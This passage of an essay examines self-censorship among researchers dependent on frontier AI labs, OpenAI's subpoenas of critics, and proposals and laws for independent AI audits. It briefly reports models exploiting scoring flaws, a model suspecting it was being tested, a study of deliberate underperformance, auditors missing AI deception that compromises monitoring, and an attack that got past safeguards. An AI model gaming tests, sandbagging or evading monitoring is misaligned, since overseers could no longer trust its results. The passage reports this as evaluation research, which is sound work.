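The remedy depends on which explanation is true. If a lab made a believable promise never to punish critics, 15 more people in the frightened group might become critics, but the promise would change nothing under the other two explanations. Paying people to study lobbying records would help under the last explanation but do little for people who were afraid.

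Even if equal numbers of dependent and independent researchers criticised a lab, the dependent ones could still be censoring themselves. They often see more, because access is one of the things they depend on a lab for. Suppose 20 people in each group had criticised a lab. If 35 of the dependent researchers had seen something worth criticising, 15 would still be keeping quiet.

### What would separate the explanations?

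Researchers could learn more than a count would show by comparing what people say anonymously with what they say under their own names, and by following individuals as their dependence on a lab begins or ends.

| Why dependent people criticise less | Their anonymous answers | What happens when the dependence ends |
|---|---|---|
| They are afraid | As critical as anyone's | They speak up soon, including about things they knew earlier |
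| Critics avoid the labs | Less critical | Nothing |
| They agree with the labs | Less critical | Nothing, unless they change their minds |
| They advise the labs in private | As critical as anyone's | They may go public, having lost the private route |
| Technical work pays better | Often "don't know" | Nothing, unless the new job rewards it |
| They lack information | Often "don't know" | Nothing, or they know even less |

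Anonymity makes most people blunter, so a useful test compares how much it increases criticism from researchers who depend on the labs and from those who don't. Suppose an anonymous survey raised the share of critics among independent researchers from 40% to 50%. The same 10-point rise among dependent researchers, from 10% to 20%, would be no sign of fear, but a rise from 10% to 50% would mean something was keeping them quiet in public.

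Neither comparison can show whether people stay quiet out of fear or because they prefer to advise labs privately. An investigator would have to ask whether they ever gave that advice. Someone who prefers to work behind the scenes should be able to produce a critical memo, or a lab employee who remembers receiving one. Many people will have both motives, and criticizing a lab privately is also more comfortable.

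Nobody seems to have published either comparison for people who depend on frontier labs. The closest examples of change over time are still employees, such as Leike and Coxon, who spoke out as they left. No outsider's opinions appear to have been documented both before and after a grant, an application or an access agreement.

The best first-hand admission comes from *What just happened?*, a long critical history of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021. The writer says that "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", along with a habit of assuming good motives, stopped the field from recognising who was misleading themselves or others. While preparing the history, the writer reread an old post that questioned the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found they had strongly downvoted it.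 They think they did this because they were scared the community would alienate OpenAI.

This account is unusually specific about both the act and the motive. But the writer is guessing at their own past motive, which concerned the whole community's relationship with OpenAI rather than their own career. It could have been fear, or a belief that friendly relations would do more good. The act also differed slightly from self-censorship, since the writer was helping to make someone else's criticism less visible.

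The same history includes a possible example of private dissent. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, worked at OpenAI while it was building larger and larger language models. The writer understands that he opposed this strategy inside the company, but can't find any public criticism of OpenAI from his time there. If that is right, he objected in private but not in public, though the writer concedes that it is normal not to criticise an employer. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, where he can again object in private.

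### Fear without dependence

A company can frighten people who want nothing from it. In 2025, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit, which accused it of abandoning its non-profit mission, to subpoena organisations that had criticised it. At least seven non-profits say they received subpoenas. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among them, and the Midas Project was another.

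OpenAI asked Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, for its communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and about its support for SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says OpenAI wanted every text message and document his group had about the company's restructuring. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston told an interviewer that OpenAI also asked about every former employee and congressional office the group had spoken to.

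OpenAI had a reason for some of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued, and wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI also said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence, not to start new lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Kwon presented them as routine fact-finding.

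The reason fits some requests better than others. A party to a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent paid for a supporting brief. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53. Musk had endorsed an earlier California AI bill, so OpenAI might have suspected a link, but that is a weak reason to demand a campaign group's discussions of legislation. Kwon also said that the Midas Project had appeared "suddenly" around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that his group had formed 19 months earlier, had never taken Musk's money, and had called OpenAI "saintly in comparison" with Musk's company, xAI. Musk first sued at roughly the time the group formed, so Kwon was about right on the timing, but that doesn't prove Musk funded the group.

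The best evidence on whether OpenAI's subpoenas silenced anyone is Zeff's (2025) TechCrunch article, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Many of the non-profit leaders Zeff contacted that week would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. OpenAI may not have been the only cause, because others in Silicon Valley, including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, were attacking AI safety groups the same week.

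This is evidence of fear, and as far as is known, it comes from people who mostly needed nothing from OpenAI. It doesn't measure the gap between anonymous and signed opinions, because Zeff doesn't say how many leaders he contacted or how many asked for anonymity, and readers can't compare an anonymous comment with what the same person would have signed. One fairly mild comment, which he attributes only to a "prominent AI safety leader", describes a growing split between OpenAI's researchers, who often publish work on risks, and its lobbyists, who opposed SB 53.

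Some people spoke openly. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had not received a subpoena, told Zeff that OpenAI meant to silence critics and discourage other non-profits. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, quotes Steven Adler, who suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew about the subpoenas.

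The subpoena recipients who went public have kept speaking out. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas in early August 2025, one for Encode and one for himself, and described them in a widely read post in October. He waited about two months, until after the governor signed SB 53, which may have been out of caution or for tactical reasons. The Future of Life Institute went on grading OpenAI, and a year later the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law. But we would expect to hear from these groups, and we would not know about an organisation that dropped a planned report after reading about the subpoenas.

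Johnston thinks the subpoena could have shut his group down even if it had frightened no one. Insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage, and he suggested that making an organisation uninsurable is another way to restrict its speech, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. A large company can afford a legal dispute far more easily than a small non-profit can. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, worries that this imbalance will grow once AI companies have many AI agents to do their legal work.

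The watchdogs' sources may be the people most affected. Outsiders learn about disputes with staff and abandoned safety work mainly from former employees. OpenAI asked the Midas Project about every former employee the group had spoken to. Someone who has just left OpenAI and reads about that request has a reason not to get in touch, even if the Midas Project itself isn't afraid. No former employee seems to have said publicly that the request put them off.

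## What would let dependent researchers speak freely?

Most proposals for protecting outside critics would change who pays them or what they can see. These changes would help evaluators, who rely on labs for fees and access. Few would help a doctoral student who keeps quiet because she wants a job, since labs could still reject any applicant they chose.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want labs to stop paying their assessors directly. Each leading AI company would instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million.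 Charities could add more.

A company would then find it harder to punish an assessor for a bad report. It couldn't cancel the assessor's contract, which would be with the fund, and it couldn't cut its contribution if it kept to the formula. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions, which Koivula and Tlaie don't specify. The fund would also move assessors to a different company after a set period, so that none came to rely on one lab.

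In finance, by contrast, the audited company pays its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and, in their account, ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the United States created a public board to oversee auditors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the profession has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest.

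Suppose an evaluator charges a lab $1 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the work by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is a full year's fees. Under the fund, the lab couldn't end the work, so that cost would disappear. But the lab could still be slow to hand over documents, or stop inviting the evaluator to projects outside the fund.

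The fund would become a gatekeeper, and an assessor who fell out with its managers could lose work on every lab at once. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the companies would help to design the institution that checks them. Published criteria for choosing assessors would limit favouritism, and the forum has used an outside manager before, when it started its existing AI Safety Fund.

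If membership in a pooled fund is voluntary, a company that dislikes its reports can leave, so membership probably needs to be required by law. Nobody appears to have set up such a fund, although Anthropic favours pooled or government money in the long run.

### What a serious audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could be hired to do the audits the paper recommends. It proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It also defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

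| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months, mostly testing models remotely | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
| 2 | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to models' inner workings | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
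| 3 | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous, with several teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

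The levels would make an evaluator's silence easier to interpret. A level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so a reader who knows the level can tell that "we found no problem" doesn't rule out a hidden one. METR had no such label in 2023, when some people wrongly assumed it was auditing the labs.

*Frontier AI Auditing* found that existing assessments fell well short of this in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Their contracts were confidential and varied between evaluators, and companies could influence when evaluators worked, what they examined and what they published. Some system cards didn't name the evaluators. Evaluators mostly tested models once and rarely looked at how a company was run. The embedding agreements of November 2026 provide more access, but companies still take part voluntarily.

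The paper asks for independence rules that would be familiar to an accountant:

- The lead auditor should own no direct stake in the company, and other staff should disclose any they hold.
- An audit firm should avoid depending on one client for a large share of its revenue, and should keep audits separate from consulting.
- People who move between auditors and labs, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period.
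- Public, standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

Paying an auditor the same fee whatever the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable report. One auditing proposal acknowledges this and calls for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, which it would require for level 3 audits.

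The revenue rule would be hard to follow. Other professions often treat a client as too important once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the five leading labs would get 20% of its revenue from each if they paid equally, so it would need customers outside the frontier labs to stay under either limit. A firm would need more than $10 million in total revenue to keep a $1 million audit below 10%. The paper concedes that AI may need a higher threshold.

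Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab and still holds its shares might also leave too few people to do audits. Many experts on frontier models are in this position, and they often can't sell their shares quickly because the company is private. As a compromise, the paper proposes letting recent lab employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit that someone else leads.

### Standards that evaluators and labs have written

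Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends the AEF-1 standard as a baseline for contracts with labs. Under AEF-1, payment can't depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A young evaluator negotiating with a large company can cite the standard instead of asking for a favour. But the company can still reject the terms, and disclosing dependence doesn't remove it. METR is stricter and refuses payment from labs and donations from their employees.

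OpenAI's own guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), covers how to run a test and what to report. Under this guidance, evaluators should state what the test is meant to show, which tools and how much computing power the model could use, and how they checked for misleading results, such as a high score that a model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that it could do tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR's reviewers discounted successes that came from such shortcuts.

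The playbook doesn't cover who pays evaluators, how they stay independent or whether they can publish without permission. Even the disclosures it recommends are subject to security and confidentiality concerns. It could still help evaluators to speak, because an awkward result is easier to include when every report is expected to have a section for it. Apollo, for example, found little sign that GPT-5.5 deliberately underperformed in its tests, but also reported that in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. OpenAI repeats this figure in the playbook.

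The same guidance could also make outside criticism easier to dismiss. OpenAI argues that a weak setup can understate what a model can do, and cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which ten times as much computing improved performance by up to 59%. The technical point is fair, but a university group that can't afford that much computing might find a dangerous ability, publish it, and be told that its setup was too crude to support the claim. OpenAI gives the evaluators it works with advice on getting the best performance from its models, so independent critics may find the standard harder to meet.

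### What the law requires

Illinois has the strictest audit law in the United States. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the largest developers don't have to get annual outside audits until 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

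The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars audit fees that depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

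Suppose an auditor finds that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run before releasing a model. If the lapse is material, the auditor must describe it. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but not a finding merely because it is embarrassing. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why.

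The lab chooses and pays the auditor, then redacts and publishes the report. It can also impose confidentiality on the auditor, who may then be unable to object publicly to a misleading redaction. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Under the act, auditors check whether a lab has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a lab that followed a weak framework could still pass.

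A California law enacted in September 2026 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors will be able to carry out the audits it covers, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors must turn down work where a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must give the audited company a signed report, but the law's official summary doesn't mention a duty to publish it. A companion law, SB 813, sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law, according to CIO Dive.

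AB 1405 is one of the few measures that deal with jobs. It bars registered auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions also banned them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that ban. Auditors can therefore apply to a lab as soon as they finish auditing it, and that prospect may influence what they report.

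The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature, arguing that AI auditing has no agreed standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, a supporter compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on and called the bill a good first step. The Chamber has a point, since registration doesn't show that an auditor is any good. But the state has until 2029, and standards such as AEF-1 already exist.

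The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since August 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code sets out when a company needs an independent assessment. In the safety chapter, published in July 2025, signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing models and publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain conditions. Signatories can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. The code's main weakness is that companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

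The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less force. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would break its commitment but not the law.

| Measure | Independence | Publication | In effect |
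|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest on either side, and no fee tied to results | Company publishes a redacted report within 30 days | Audits from 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No conflicting ties, and no job talks during the audit | Report goes to the audited company | 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Independent assessors in certain cases | Company can't normally delay evaluators by more than 30 business days | Since 2025, for signatories |
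| White House accord | An external auditor | No legal duty | Signed September 2026 |

Audit requirements are vulnerable to lobbying. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Much of the technology industry also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join that campaign. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, has put independent audits on the federal agenda.

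### Public computing and government evaluators

Public computing would also make researchers less dependent on labs for credits. A researcher with time on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the American public programme that is becoming permanent, can run open models without asking a lab for credits, so she has none to lose if the lab dislikes her paper. But the $35 million award for the programme's new centre is less than Koivula and Tlaie would ask a single large company to pay into their fund.

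The programme also can't give her unreleased models. Some of its credits come from AI companies, but a company that wanted to punish her would have to withdraw its gift from everyone.

Government evaluators at Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and the labs don't pay their salaries. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two bodies with concrete improvements to the company's systems. AISI has also produced unwelcome results, such as finding a single attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every type of malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied.

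These bodies test models through partnerships with the companies, so they too need to stay on good terms with them. They also answer to governments, which may want to attract AI companies or avoid embarrassing them. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, belong to a network for this testing, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. Better measurement would help everyone who tests models, but it isn't the same as checking whether a company keeps its promises.

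*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues against relying mainly on governments, because most struggle to hire and keep enough experts or to keep up with the industry, and because giving one institution all the oversight would concentrate power. It favors private auditors under public supervision, as in finance. This brings back the problem of who pays, so the common fund and public supervision would work better together than separately.

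### What would help someone who wants a lab job?

The doctoral student who deleted her post had found a flaw in a published safety test. She needed no fees, unreleased models or computing power to write about it. A common fund wouldn't pay her, and a safe harbour wouldn't protect her application. Illinois bans retaliation against whistleblowers, but the ban covers only employees whose work involves the risk of serious safety incidents, not rejected applicants.

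Cooling-off periods wouldn't cover her either, though they might help her if she became an evaluator. An evaluator who can't join a lab for a year has less reason to please it now. The objection is that such a rule makes evaluation a worse career for the young researchers it needs, many of whom hope to work at a lab later. A fund could pay them during the waiting year, but nobody seems to have proposed this.

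A measure would help the student directly only if it reduced either the chance that she would lose the job over her post or the amount she would lose. She estimated the chance at 2% and the loss at $600,000, so the expected loss was $12,000, compared with a benefit of $2,000.

A lab could lower the chance that public criticism hurts an applicant by promising in writing not to count it against them, and by keeping candidates' posts from interviewers unless the posts are relevant to the job. If she believed the promise enough to halve her estimate of the risk, her expected loss would fall to $6,000, but she would still delete the post. She also couldn't check whether the lab had kept its word unless it let an outsider compare how critics and other applicants fared.

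Better jobs elsewhere would reduce what she stands to lose. If Illinois's law and others like it create a large auditing profession, she might find a job that pays $50,000 a year less than the lab, instead of $200,000 less. She would then risk losing $150,000 over three years, and at a 2% risk her expected loss would be $3,000, still more than the benefit of publishing. Adding the hiring promise would cut the expected loss to $1,500, and she would publish.

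This would work only if auditing firms were willing to hire a known critic. A firm that relies on labs for its fees might worry that she would put off clients. A firm paid by a common fund would worry less, and might even want her because she had found a flaw that others missed. The fund could help the student after all, by giving her an employer that doesn't need the lab's approval.
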